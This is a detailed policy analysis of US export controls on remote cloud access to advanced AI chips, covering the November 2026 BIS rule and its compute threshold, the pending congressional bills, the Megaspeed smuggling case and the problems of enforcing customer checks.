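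Freshfields warns data center companies of "a significant new dimension of export control risk" and advises them to review their technical systems, customer checks and contracts before the bill passes. The bill would let BIS choose the countries, items and license requirements, so a provider signing a five-year contract today can't know whether it will be able to serve the customer for the full term. The Senate bill offers some help by requiring Commerce to hold a public roundtable with industry and then, within a year of enactment, publish a report on reducing compliance costs, protecting privacy and speeding up license decisions. The House bill has no such requirement.

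A milder bill, the Cloud Security Act, would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to Commerce. Democrat Josh Gottheimer and Republican John Moolenaar introduced it in the House in June 2026, according to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). Honest customers would not have to wait for licenses, but the system would depend on providers' willingness to look for and report misuse by their own paying customers.

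### What would the bill add now?

The November 2026 rule already requires licenses for chips in foreign data centers that serve companies headquartered in D:5 countries or Macau. Its largest gap is in the United States. Rogelberg cites an estimate by the Center for Technology and Statecraft, a research group, that about 13% of China's remote access to American AI chips comes from US data centers. ByteDance accounts for most of that. The center expects it to be renting the equivalent of about 60,000 top Blackwell chips from American cloud providers by the end of 2026.

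At about 2.5 H100-equivalents each, those chips come to 150,000 H100-equivalents. If ByteDance accounts for nearly all of the 13%, China's total remote access would be around 1.2 million, slightly above ChinaTalk's central estimate. But the ByteDance figure is very uncertain. The center's range is 10,000 to 200,000 Blackwells, or 25,000 to 500,000 H100-equivalents, and some of the chips may serve TikTok's American business rather than a Chinese AI laboratory.

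Under either version of the bill, BIS could require a license for ByteDance staff in Beijing to use chips in Virginia through IaaS, once the Secretary had made the necessary finding. Currently, BIS can require one only if the work falls under an existing control on weapons or military intelligence.

The bill would mainly strengthen BIS's legal position on foreign data centers. BIS would have power over remote access itself, so it would not need to argue that a new rental changes a chip's use. The House bill would also extend BIS's power to software and AI models, which the November rule does not cover.

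The Senate bill covers only four countries, while the rule covers every D:5 country, including Cuba. If the bill passed, a data center operator might argue that Congress had set the limits of BIS's power over rentals and that the rule exceeded them. BIS could reply that the rule controls chips, not remote access, and that the bill leaves its existing powers intact. The Senate text has no sentence preserving those powers, but Congress could prevent the dispute by adding one.

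Under either bill, BIS could still withdraw the November rule, just as the Trump administration abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule. The AI Overwatch Act might constrain the executive branch more. According to Capitol Releases, it would require Commerce to certify to Congress that exports of advanced AI chips will not facilitate remote access by unauthorized parties. But that certification concerns exported chips, and Faisal says the defense bill's remote-access language is aimed at overseas data centers. If that description is complete, ByteDance could keep renting chips in Virginia after the defense bill became law.

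## What does the November 2026 rule require?

Since November 19, 2026, suppliers have needed a license to send advanced AI chips to a foreign data center if they know it will provide a large amount of computing power to companies headquartered in D:5 countries or Macau. They also need a license to ship these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is an American company. BIS issued the rule 18 months after abandoning the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which would have limited how many chips most countries could have, regardless of who used them.

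### The AI Diffusion Rule

The AI Diffusion Rule, formally BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), would have required licenses for advanced AI chips worldwide. BIS published it on January 15, 2025, five days before Donald Trump took office. The rule would have largely exempted close allies and kept D:5 countries under a policy of denial. For the countries in between, including Malaysia, BIS planned to approve most applications until a country's chips reached a combined TPP of 790 million, or about 50,000 H100-equivalents, according to the law firm Hughes Hubbard & Reed. A license exception would also have allowed exports of up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s.

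This system would have limited cloud access mainly by limiting the supply of chips to rent. The cluster Aolani planned to build for ByteDance in Malaysia, at about 90,000 H100-equivalents, would have been nearly twice the country's allocation. An operator could have avoided the national cap by becoming a "validated end user", a company that BIS has vetted in advance. Under BIS guidance, such a company would get its own allocation, separate from the host country's. Any other operator's data center would have counted against the national cap, whether it served Malaysian hospitals or ByteDance.

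Chipmakers objected to both the rule and how it was made. The Semiconductor Industry Association complained to BIS that the outgoing administration had drafted "novel, complex, and economically significant" controls in its last days without formally consulting the industry (SIA (2025)). Allied governments also protested, according to Morrison Foerster. In May 2025, days before companies had to start complying, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule, told its enforcement officials not to enforce it in the meantime, and promised a replacement "in the future" (*BIS to rescind rule on export controls for AI chips*).

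BIS also warned that using advanced Chinese chips, including some of Huawei's Ascend models, risked violating US export controls. That warning still matters to any foreign data center operator considering a switch to Huawei to avoid US conditions on its customers.

### The guidance of May 31, 2026

A year later the replacement had not appeared, but BIS confirmed in guidance on May 31, 2026 that the license requirement for companies headquartered in D:5 countries or Macau also covers sales to their subsidiaries elsewhere. Those subsidiaries could still rent the chips.

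China's commerce ministry responded on June 4 by urging the United States to "correct its erroneous practices as soon as possible" (Global Times, *China urges US to correct erroneous practices*, 2026). In November, BIS applied the same headquarters test to rentals. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the rule's official text, describes the new control as "a logical extension of existing controls."

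### When a data center's chips need a license

The new control is in section 744.24 of the EAR. It requires a license when all of these conditions are met:

1. The item is an advanced AI chip, a computer containing one, or related software or technology. High-bandwidth memory sold separately is outside this control.
2. Someone exports the item, reexports it, or transfers it within a foreign country.
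3. That person knows that the item is for use in a data center that will provide computing power, directly or indirectly, to an entity headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau, or to one whose ultimate parent is.
4. The computing power provided exceeds 12,000,000 TPP.

The official text calls the chips "super intelligence" items because a 2026 executive order replaced the term "artificial intelligence" in government documents. The control covers the same chips as before.

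The 1,000 H100s that the Beijing firm rented from a Malaysian-owned data center have a combined TPP of about 15.8 million, so a seller who knew about the arrangement would now need a license to deliver them. The same would be true if the data center were in Japan or Norway, because the requirement depends on where the customer has its headquarters, although *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes the affected data centers as being in embargoed countries.

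The customer's nationality does not matter. A Chinese graduate student using a Japanese university's cluster is not an entity headquartered in China, and neither is the university. A start-up that moved its headquarters from Beijing to Singapore would also seem to fall outside the control, as long as it had no parent company in China. However, BIS expects suppliers and data centers to investigate "direct or indirect ownership or control" by people in the listed countries, so the start-up would at least face questions. Whether operators can reliably establish who owns or controls a customer is a matter of enforcement.

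Because BIS reviews applications case by case, the rules still make it easier for a Chinese company to rent chips than to own them. Under BIS's January 2026 rule, a Chinese company that wants to put its own chips in a Japanese data center faces a presumption of denial. That presumption does not apply if a Japanese company owns the chips and rents them to the same Chinese company, though nobody outside the government yet knows how many licenses BIS will grant.

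### How many chips is 12,000,000 TPP?

Dividing the threshold by the TPP of one H100 gives the number of chips:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758

A data center can provide 757 H100s to these customers and stay just under the limit. The 758th takes it over. That is about 95 servers with eight chips each. The H200 does arithmetic at the same speed as the H100, so the number is the same. The newer B200 is worth about 2.5 H100s:

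12,000,000 ÷ (2.5 × 15,832) ≈ 303

About 38 B200 servers are therefore enough to reach the limit. Because BIS set the limit in TPP, the number of chips allowed will keep falling as chips improve, unless BIS raises the limit.

The large deals that journalists have reported are all far above the threshold. INF Tech's 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia are more than seven times the threshold, Tencent's 15,000 B200s in Japan are about 50 times, and Aolani's planned cluster is almost 120 times.

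A company could still adapt an existing model or train one smaller than DeepSeek's V3 while staying below the limit. At the efficiency DeepSeek reported for V3, 757 H100s running without interruption could repeat that training run in about five months. That is too slow for a company trying to keep up with leading AI developers, and it leaves no chips for experiments. The threshold looks like a reasonable compromise if the aim is to stop large-scale training without making data centers worldwide investigate every small account.

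#### Linked data centers

BIS adds up the computing power across "linked data centers" because a customer could easily get around a limit on single buildings by renting 700 H100s in each of ten. Morrison Foerster describes linked data centers as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. A provider that rents a Chinese company 400 H100s at each of two sites in Johor exceeds the threshold only if the sites are linked.

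Morrison Foerster advises providers with several sites to consider separating the machines that serve these customers from the rest of their network. Some Chinese customers could accept this, because a company can answer users' questions or run many small experiments on unconnected clusters, though such clusters are of little use for training one large model. Much of the computing that Chinese companies need to serve their products could move to smaller, separate sites if providers are willing to build them.

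It is less clear how BIS will count several small customers. Its explanation of the rule refers to computing power for "an entity" in one place and for "companies" in another. If ten unrelated Chinese firms each rent 100 H100s in the same building, their total exceeds the threshold, but no single firm is close to it. The cautious reading would be to add them together, because the threshold is an "aggregate" figure. Morrison Foerster lists the threshold and the aggregation method among the main issues that companies should address in comments to BIS.

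#### Later changes of use

If a data center takes on Chinese customers after a sale, BIS treats the change as a transfer that needs its own license, even if the seller honestly believed the data center had none. Suppose a Japanese operator buys 1,000 H100s for a carmaker in Nagoya, and two years later Tencent replaces the carmaker. The original sale needed no license under section 744.24, but the operator must get one before it gives Tencent the machines. The duty falls on whoever makes the change, even if that party had no role in the original purchase.

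BIS first proposed this theory in its May 2025 policy statement, when it applied only to weapons and military-intelligence work. The November rule applies it to ordinary commercial customers. The threshold of 758 H100s keeps ordinary logins from needing a license.

#### No exemption for minimum content

Under the de minimis rule, the EAR normally exempt a foreign-made product if controlled American parts make up a small enough share of its value. Section 744.24 makes an exception so that a manufacturer abroad cannot avoid US control by building American chips into a larger, more expensive system. Morrison Foerster calls this a "see-through" provision because BIS looks through the finished machine to the chips inside.

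When BIS formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, it also kept the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for advanced computing. Under a foreign direct product rule, chips made abroad with American technology are subject to the EAR. Section 744.24 can therefore still apply to a chip that goes directly from a factory in Taiwan to a data center in Japan.

### The exception for recommendation systems

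BIS does not require a license for "commercial recommender systems", such as software that chooses which products a shopper sees or which video plays next. It says these systems "do not pose the same national security threat" as advanced AI models. The exception greatly benefits ByteDance, whose TikTok feed is a recommender, and Chinese online retailers such as Alibaba.

The exception is hard to apply because chips can switch tasks. A cluster that ranks videos in the evening can train a language model overnight, and the provider may see only that the machines are busy. To rely on the exception safely, a provider would have to know what its customer is running, which many cloud customers expect to keep private. The exception avoids disrupting shopping sites needlessly, but a dishonest customer can easily claim to qualify for it.

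### Existing services and the 90-day deadline

Many data centers were already serving Chinese customers when BIS published the rule. Those providing more than the threshold must obtain a license within 90 days of November 19 (by February 17, 2027) or "face future export restrictions". A pending application is apparently not enough. Separately, BIS gave qualifying shipments already in transit a 30-day grace period.

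The public can comment until January 19, 2027, which leaves BIS 29 days to change the requirement before the deadline. Data centers will have to prepare to comply before they know whether BIS will change it.

This part of the rule also has the weakest legal basis. Suppose a Malaysian company lawfully bought 1,000 H100s in 2025 and has rented them to the same Beijing firm ever since. Nobody is shipping the chips, and neither their user nor their use has changed. The 2018 Act gives BIS power over exports, reexports and transfers, and it is hard to see how continuing the rental counts as any of these. The company could also point out that BIS's advisory opinions had treated such rentals as outside the EAR. This is presumably why Morrison Foerster regards BIS's claims about earlier deployments as open to challenge.

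BIS might treat renewing a contract or adding machines to it as a new transfer. The rule would then eventually cover many existing customers, but some Chinese companies have signed contracts for five to seven years.

BIS may have worded the threat to avoid this problem. It warns operators of restrictions on future exports, rather than fines for continuing. It can impose those restrictions by putting a company on the Entity List or by sending its suppliers an is-informed letter, and neither requires BIS to prove that the company broke a rule. A data center that expects to buy more Nvidia chips would gain little from winning the legal argument if it lost its supplier.

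### Does the rule reach data centers inside the United States?

The official text is inconsistent about which data centers the rule covers. BIS's summary refers to "overseas data centers" and its introduction to "foreign data centers", but the passage describing section 744.24 refers to data centers "wherever located". Read alone, that phrase could include data centers in the United States.

The first step of the control excludes data centers in the United States in nearly every case, because it requires a license only for an export, a reexport or a transfer within a foreign country. When Nvidia sells chips in California to a data center in Virginia, it does none of these. Importing the chips from Taiwan is not a reexport either, because a reexport goes from one foreign country to another. "Wherever located" therefore seems to mean any foreign country, whether or not BIS considers it risky.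 The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* likewise describes the target as data centers in third countries.

This is because BIS chose an end-use control, Section 744.24, which regulates the movement of chips according to what they will be used for. It does not regulate renting. The Beijing firm does not apply for anything when it logs in, and any license belongs to the supplier or the data center. BIS could issue such a rule without waiting for Congress, but the rule does not cover chips that never leave the United States. ByteDance can therefore keep renting chips in Virginia, and American universities can keep giving foreign students accounts on their clusters.

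An American provider might link a data center in Virginia to one in Toronto and offer both to a Chinese customer as a single service. The Virginia chips would not need a license themselves, but BIS might count them toward the threshold when the provider ships chips to Toronto. As Morrison Foerster describes it, BIS's definition of linked data centers has no exception for US sites.

### Licenses for five more countries

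The second main part of the rule, the license requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, depends on destination alone. BIS considers these countries to have a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion", meaning that buyers there might pass chips on to China. The 12,000,000 TPP threshold does not apply, so a Malaysian bank that wants a single server for its own staff is covered, even if it has never had a Chinese customer. The Secretary of Commerce can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

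Companies headquartered in the United States, and their subsidiaries, can still receive chips in the five countries without this license. In return, the supplier must file monthly reports (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). The exemption gives American cloud companies an advantage over local ones. For example, Microsoft can expand in Johor while a Malaysian competitor waits for a license.

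The exemption applies only to the five-country requirement. Oracle is an American company, so its suppliers can send chips to its cluster in Johor without a destination-based license. But if they know the chips will serve ByteDance above the threshold, they still need a license under section 744.24.

| Recipient and customer | License based on country? | License based on end use? |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysian operator, Malaysian customers | Yes | No |
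| Malaysian operator, 1,000 H100s for a Beijing firm | Yes | Yes |
| US operator in Malaysia, 1,000 H100s for a Beijing firm | No, with monthly reports | Yes |
| Japanese operator, 1,000 H100s for a Beijing firm | No | Yes |
| Japanese operator, 700 H100s for a Beijing firm | No | No |
| US operator in Virginia, any number for a Beijing firm | No | No |

BIS also warns governments that it will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" and may respond with import restrictions, new license requirements or a lower status in the export-control system. Import restrictions are an unusual penalty in an export rule, and they would hurt companies that have nothing to do with chips.

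A third part of the rule covers Chinese companies that design their own chips and have them made abroad. Foundries, the factories that make chips to other companies' designs, must presume that certain advanced chips are meant for data centers and need a license, unless they can show otherwise. BIS has given foundries and packaging companies fewer ways to overcome that presumption when the designer is in a country that faces a license requirement. Without this change, a company that lost access to rented Nvidia chips could more easily have ordered substitutes from Taiwan.

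### Who wrote the rule?

According to a BIS press release, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council (the president's foreign-policy staff) wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

The statement probably makes no legal difference, because the 2018 Act gives its powers to the president, Commerce issued the rule, and other departments regularly take part in export-control decisions. It may matter more in practice, because BIS has to interpret the rule and decide on licenses, and its officials may not know what the drafters meant by an unclear phrase. The text switches between "overseas" and "wherever located", an inconsistency that specialists might have caught, although BIS's own rules have also had many unclear passages.

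The rule's authorship also suggests that the White House wanted to control its timing. BIS released the rule days before a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping (Stanciuc, 2026, *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs*). Case-by-case licenses are useful in negotiations because the government can grant more or fewer without changing the rule's text. But there is no direct evidence that this was the purpose, and the scandal over Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed had also put pressure on the administration to act.

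### Reactions

China objected within a day. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, called the rule "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" (Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026)). "Long-arm jurisdiction" is China's usual term for applying American law to companies in other countries. The commerce ministry, which in June had only urged Washington to change course, said China would take countermeasures should the United States "insist on going its own way" (Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026)). The ministry named no particular measure, and it also asked for talks.

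Singapore first responded by reviewing the rule (EconoTimes, *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers*, 2026). Malaysia has more to lose, having attracted nearly $100 billion in data center investment since 2021. Its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said on November 18 that operators should comply (AsiaOne, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, 2026). His ministry planned to notify 117 approved data center projects once Washington officially communicated the requirements (Malaysiakini, *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*, 2026).

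The Star's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports* (2026) reports that Johari also wanted Washington to clarify the licensing requirements and the rules on providing data center services to third parties. The second request concerns the core of section 744.24, so even a government that wanted to cooperate was unsure what its companies could do. The Star's *Clearer US chip rules sought* (2026) reports calls within Malaysia for clearer guidance and more support for companies too.

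By December 1 Malaysia's position had hardened somewhat. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim accepted the rule for American companies but rejected limits on investors from elsewhere (The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026)). BIS did almost the reverse, exempting American companies from the country-based license. Anwar cannot cancel the license requirement because it applies to the chip supplier, and Nvidia will obey BIS whatever Malaysia decides. Malaysia could, however, decline to help the United States find out who is using chips already in the country.

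For now, Malaysia has offered to help but says it lacks the information. Johari told parliament the same day that Malaysian authorities did not have proper records of who was buying advanced chips. He asked the United States for the importers' names and questioned how it expected Malaysia to enforce without them (The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026)).

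## Can limits on cloud customers be enforced?

BIS can probably enforce limits on very large cloud customers, but only where the cloud provider is honest. A provider knows when someone rents hundreds of advanced chips for months, because it has to power them and bill for them. Learning who is behind the account is harder, and catching a provider that lies is harder still for BIS. US investigators spent about two years on one provider, Megaspeed, before they brought charges that named it.

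### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed is a Singapore company that rents out Nvidia chips in Malaysia and Indonesia. Alibaba has been one of its main customers, according to Thairath Online's *Who is Megaspeed?* (2025), which summarizes a Bloomberg investigation. McQue (2026) reports in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* that officials suspect Megaspeed of selling Chinese companies remote access to chips. They also suspect it of shipping chips to China. Renting to Chinese companies was generally legal until November 2026, so the criminal case is about the shipments.

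Company and customs records outline Megaspeed's history. The company began as the Singapore subsidiary of 7Road, a Chinese gaming company. In 2023 a British Virgin Islands company controlled by Alice Huang, also known as Huang Le, bought it. That November she sold it to a shell company owned by a Singaporean, Tan Yong Pong, and four days later Nvidia made Megaspeed an official cloud partner. Megaspeed ended 2023 with $5.7 million in cash. By November 2025 it had imported about 136,000 Nvidia chips worth at least $4.6 billion, about 800 times that cash balance, and had not explained who paid for them.

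The Justice Department's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026) confirms that Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. In June 2025 Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents inspected the company with Singaporean police.

The rest is allegation. On December 8, 2026, prosecutors charged Shuwei Shao, a Chinese electronics executive, with conspiring to divert servers to China "on Behalf of Megaspeed and its Customers" (Justice Department, *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment*, 2026). They added Shao to a March case against Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, and Ruei-Tsang Chang, a Super Micro employee. Prosecutors say Liaw had a broker use a Japanese front company to buy more than 1,000 servers for Megaspeed, some with Blackwell chips (Farrell, *DOJ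 links Megaspeed to multibillion-dollar Nvidia-chip smuggling scheme*, 2026). Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Shao and Chang are fugitives. Prosecutors have not charged Alice Huang, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

#### What the checks missed

Nvidia inspected Megaspeed's data centers several times in 2025. In December it said it had accounted for all the chips and that Megaspeed had no Chinese shareholders. But Megaspeed had imported tens of thousands more chips than Nvidia saw during its inspections, according to Bloomberg reporting quoted in Ben's Bites' *Sources reveal inconsistencies in Megaspeed's chip inventory*. Inspectors also reportedly found servers still sealed in their crates (Tom's Hardware), which is odd because Megaspeed earns money by running them.

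The count can be roughly checked against the available electricity. Megaspeed's largest site by far was at Bridge Data Centres in Malaysia, where it had 68.4 megawatts of capacity, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Bain Capital’s data centre unit cuts ties with Nvidia buyer* (2026). An eight-chip Nvidia server draws up to about 10 kilowatts with H100s and 14 with B200s, so the site could run perhaps 38,000 to 54,000 chips. All 136,000 would need about 170 to 240 megawatts, so Megaspeed's other sites, all much smaller, would have had to supply at least 100 megawatts between them. An inspector could have found this gap from power figures alone, though it does not prove smuggling, since some chips may have been waiting for installation.

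Inspectors who do visit can also be fooled. Prosecutors allege that the conspirators set up replica, or "dummy," servers in place of machines already shipped to China (AFP's *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026)). Counting the servers would not have exposed such a fraud, but running a test program on each one probably would have.

#### The resignation of Nvidia's chief executive

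The case became a national scandal in October 2026, when the New York Times reported that US intelligence agencies had discovered a close relationship between Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, and Alice Huang, who is not related to him. The agencies believed she was passing information to Beijing, according to the Associated Press' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns after his affair raises national security concerns* (2026). China denied trying to ensnare him. He admitted to an affair and resigned on November 12, after reports of a second affair with a subordinate. BIS issued its rule on remote access four days later.

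Nvidia's board reinstated Jensen Huang as CEO on November 23, apparently at President Trump's urging (Huamani and Madhani, 2026, *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*). The Justice Department has said it has no evidence that Huang broke the law (Scribner, 2026, *DOJ alleges new Megaspeed ties to Nvidia chip smuggling scheme*).

Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's account of Megaspeed changed within days. On December 1 he told House investigators that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed "did not divert chips to China". His written statement for the Senate two days later said only that he had not believed it was doing so (Hanson, 2026, *Jensen Huang shifts Megaspeed defense ahead of Senate testimony*). At the hearing he acknowledged for the first time that smugglers were taking Nvidia's chips to China. He also said Nvidia had learned at some point that Megaspeed did not want Nvidia to look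 into some of the chips, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Huang had known of the government's investigation since 2024, so Nvidia waited at least five months before it stopped selling to Megaspeed.

### Who owns the customer?

Under the November 2026 rule, a license depends on where the customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters. A provider can ask for registration papers, look up directors and shareholders, and see which bank account the customer pays from and which internet addresses it logs in from. But the provider cannot see a private agreement under which the registered owner takes orders from someone else. Many offshore jurisdictions, including the British Virgin Islands, do not publish who owns their companies, and American companies have not had to report their owners to the Treasury since March 2025.

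Megaspeed's papers indicated that it had a Singaporean owner from November 2023, and Alice Huang had stepped down as managing director by then. But the government's joint statement identifies her as the chief executive agents interviewed in June 2025, and prosecutors allege that an executive whose history matches hers kept "a leadership role". Reporters traced ownership records to shell companies run from Shanghai, while Nvidia said Megaspeed had no Chinese shareholders. A small cloud company is unlikely to establish who controls a customer if Nvidia could not do so for its biggest customer in Southeast Asia.

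Payment records may be more useful than registers. A company with $5.7 million that orders billions of dollars' worth of servers is spending someone else's money, and prosecutors allege that some of it was Shao's. The provider may see only the last account in a chain of transfers, but it can refuse to sign a contract until the customer explains where the money comes from. It is reasonable to require this for a contract worth hundreds of millions of dollars, but not for a customer spending $50.

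### Resellers and shell companies

Nvidia sells most of its data-center chips through server makers, distributors and other partners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling*. In late 2024 it reportedly asked Dell and Super Micro to check whether customers in Southeast Asia still had the servers they had bought (Fortune, 2025). If the charges against Liaw are true, a co-founder of Super Micro was helping the smugglers at the time.

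Smugglers can replace a broker quickly. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors described a "rotating cast" of brokers, along with an unnamed Southeast Asian company. Bloomberg's *US Said to Suspect Nvidia Chips Smuggled to Alibaba Via Thailand* (2026) identified the company as a Bangkok firm central to Thailand's national AI effort. Such a buyer would pass most background checks.

Cloud computing can be resold, which can hide the final user from the data center. Suppose a data center in Osaka leases 1,000 H100s to a Singapore company, which rents them to a laboratory in Beijing. If the laboratory connects through the reseller's servers, the data center can observe only one customer and traffic to Singapore. The November rule covers computing that a data center provides "directly or indirectly", so the arrangement needs a license if the supplier or the data center knows about it. The data center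 could require the reseller by contract to name its clients, but it would still have to trust the list.

### Demand spread over several providers

A customer can also stay under the limit at each of several providers. If a Chinese company rents 700 H100s from a firm in Japan and 700 from another in Norway, each firm sees only half of the total. Each has accurate records of the chip-hours it supplied (the number of chips multiplied by the hours of use), but calculating the total would require records from both firms, and no agency collects them.

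Cloud customers could split their computing among providers to stay under a limit, just as some bank customers split cash deposits to avoid a reporting limit. Banks file their reports with a single Treasury office, which can connect accounts at different banks. A similar register for computing would need each company to appear under the same name every time, so it would face all the problems of establishing ownership.

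However, splitting slows large training runs because the connections between distant buildings are slow. Researchers are reducing this problem. In *DiLoCo* (2023), Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained small language models on eight separate groups of machines that communicated 500 times less than usual, with no loss of quality. Serving a finished model to users is easier to split, because each group of machines can handle requests on its own.

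Splitting chips among unlinked sites to keep each one under the threshold of 12,000,000 TPP also becomes harder as the total grows. A customer would need eight sites to match INF Tech's chips in Indonesia, which a determined company could manage, but 119 to match the cluster that Aolani planned for ByteDance.

### Telling AI training from other work

Some rules depend on what the customer is doing with the chips. The November rule, for example, exempts recommendation systems, and the government has also proposed making providers report large training runs. Providers usually cannot observe what the chips are being used for, because customers encrypt their data and have good commercial reasons to keep their programs private. On a "bare-metal" rental, the provider has no software on the machine. Recent Nvidia chips can also keep data encrypted in memory while processing it, so even the machine's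 owner cannot read it.

The provider can still see some signs of a customer's activity from outside. It knows how many chips the customer reserved, for how long, and whether the customer paid for the fast connections that training requires. It can also measure electricity use and traffic volume. Training typically keeps every chip busy for weeks and produces regular bursts of traffic as the chips share their results. Serving users produces traffic that rises and falls with the time of day, much of it entering and leaving the data center.

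These signs can justify suspicion that a customer is training a model, but they can't confirm it. A customer that wants to hide a training run can add artificial traffic or pause at night, though this makes the run less efficient. Training has also become harder to recognize. Developers now improve models partly by having them generate huge numbers of answers and rewarding the best, and this generation looks much like serving users.

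Watching international network traffic would not catch every transfer either. In March 2025, Chinese engineers reportedly flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of training data and planned to carry the finished models home (Fortune (2025)).

A limit on the amount of computing avoids most of this difficulty, since the provider needs only its billing records to apply it.

### Providers outside the United States

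BIS can subpoena an American cloud provider but cannot compel a Malaysian one to hand over its customer list. Its agents also need the host government's cooperation to inspect a site abroad, which they had in Singapore in 2025. From Washington, BIS can see export records, some foreign customs data and whatever Nvidia shares, but not a foreign provider's logins and invoices. Malaysia says it lacks proper records even of who is buying the chips.

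BIS has leverage over these companies because they need more chips. Their landlords and lenders also put pressure on them. In February 2026 Bridge Data Centres, owned by the American investment firm Bain Capital, told its lenders that it had given all of Megaspeed's capacity to another cloud company, Zenlayer. Bridge gave no reason, but it was seeking billions of dollars in new loans at the time. Few regulators could have removed such a large tenant so quickly. The removal also left it unclear where Megaspeed's servers would go, so investigators may have lost track of machines they had known how to find.

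A provider that runs smuggled or Chinese chips has less to fear from BIS, though it could still lose American software or bank loans.

### BIS's staff and budget

Congress gave BIS about $235 million for fiscal year 2026, which ended in September, up from $191 million the year before. Megaspeed's chips alone cost almost 20 times BIS's annual budget. BIS had 500 to 600 employees in 2024 to handle every kind of dual-use export, from machine tools to viruses. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist reported in their CNAS paper *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) that a single export control officer covered Southeast Asia and Australia.

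The licensing workload of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is growing. BIS expected its January 2026 chip rule to add 100 license applications a year. The November rule will probably add many more, since Malaysia alone has 117 approved data center projects. Each application may require BIS to judge who owns an overseas customer.

The government points to its prosecutions as evidence that enforcement works. Under the current Trump administration, prosecutors have charged 17 defendants in six investigations into the smuggling of chips worth billions of dollars. These cases show that agents can build prosecutions, but not how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI's estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents suggests that a lot does.

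With so few staff, BIS has to make companies do most of the checking. Commerce tried to require this of cloud providers in 2024.

### The know-your-customer proposal of January 2024

Banks must verify their customers' identities, a duty called "know your customer". On January 29, 2024, Commerce proposed a similar duty for American IaaS providers. It relied on the 1977 International Emergency Economic Powers Act instead of the 2018 Act. The 1977 statute lets the president regulate transactions in which foreigners have an interest once he has declared an emergency, so Commerce did not have to argue that renting a computer was an export. Unlike the November 2026 rule, the proposal could therefore cover chips in Virginia.

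It was based on two presidential orders. Donald Trump signed the first in January 2021 to stop foreign hackers from renting American servers under false names. Joe Biden signed the second, a broad order on AI, in October 2023.

#### Identity checks and reports on training

The proposal would have required each provider to write and follow a customer identification program. The provider would first determine whether a customer was foreign. If so, it would collect the customer's name, address, email address, telephone number, source of payment and the internet addresses used to log in, and then verify the customer's identity. It would do the same for the customer's "beneficial owners", meaning people who held at least 25% of the company or had substantial control over it. Providers would also have had to make their foreign resellers run the same checks, and to stop dealing with any that refused.

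The second duty concerned AI. A provider that learned that a foreign customer was training a large model with capabilities useful for cyberattacks would have had to report it to Commerce within 15 days. Biden's order had set a provisional line at 10<sup>26</sup> operations for one training run. That line was very high. An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second at its peak, and training runs typically achieve around 40% of the peak. At that rate, the 757 H100s allowed under the November 2026 threshold would perform about 10<sup>25</sup> operations in a year:

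757 × 0.4 × 990 × 10<sup>12</sup> × 31.5 million seconds ≈ 9.4 × 10<sup>24</sup>

A customer could have rented ten times as many chips for a year without exceeding the threshold. But the identity checks had no minimum, so they would have applied even to a foreign student renting a small server for a few dollars a month.

#### The objections

Cloud companies complained about the cost and predicted that foreign customers would leave for providers that asked fewer questions. They also pointed out that they often could not know whether a customer was training a model, let alone what the model could do.

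Civil-liberties advocates objected to the loss of anonymity. A provider cannot tell who is foreign without asking everyone, so Americans would have had to identify themselves too. Dissidents and journalists who rent servers under false names would have had to trust a company with their real ones, and thieves could have stolen those records. Giving the information to officials was also a problem, because the Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally bars public cloud providers from sharing customer records with the government without legal process.

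The privacy objection is strongest against the identity checks on small accounts, which would have done little to restrict AI training. It is much weaker for a company that rents a thousand H100s, because such a customer already negotiates a contract and can hardly expect to remain anonymous.

Commerce took comments until the end of April 2024 and never issued a final rule. Trump revoked Biden's AI order in January 2025, which removed the instruction to collect reports on training. His own 2021 order stayed in place, but as of 2026 providers still had no binding duty to verify their customers.

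#### Research proposals for a narrower scheme

In October 2023, the same month as Biden's order, Janet Egan and Lennart Heim's *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* proposed a narrower version, with checks only on customers who rent enough computing to train the most advanced models. The government would set the threshold with the industry and adjust it as technology changed. Providers would keep records on those few customers and report the high-risk ones.

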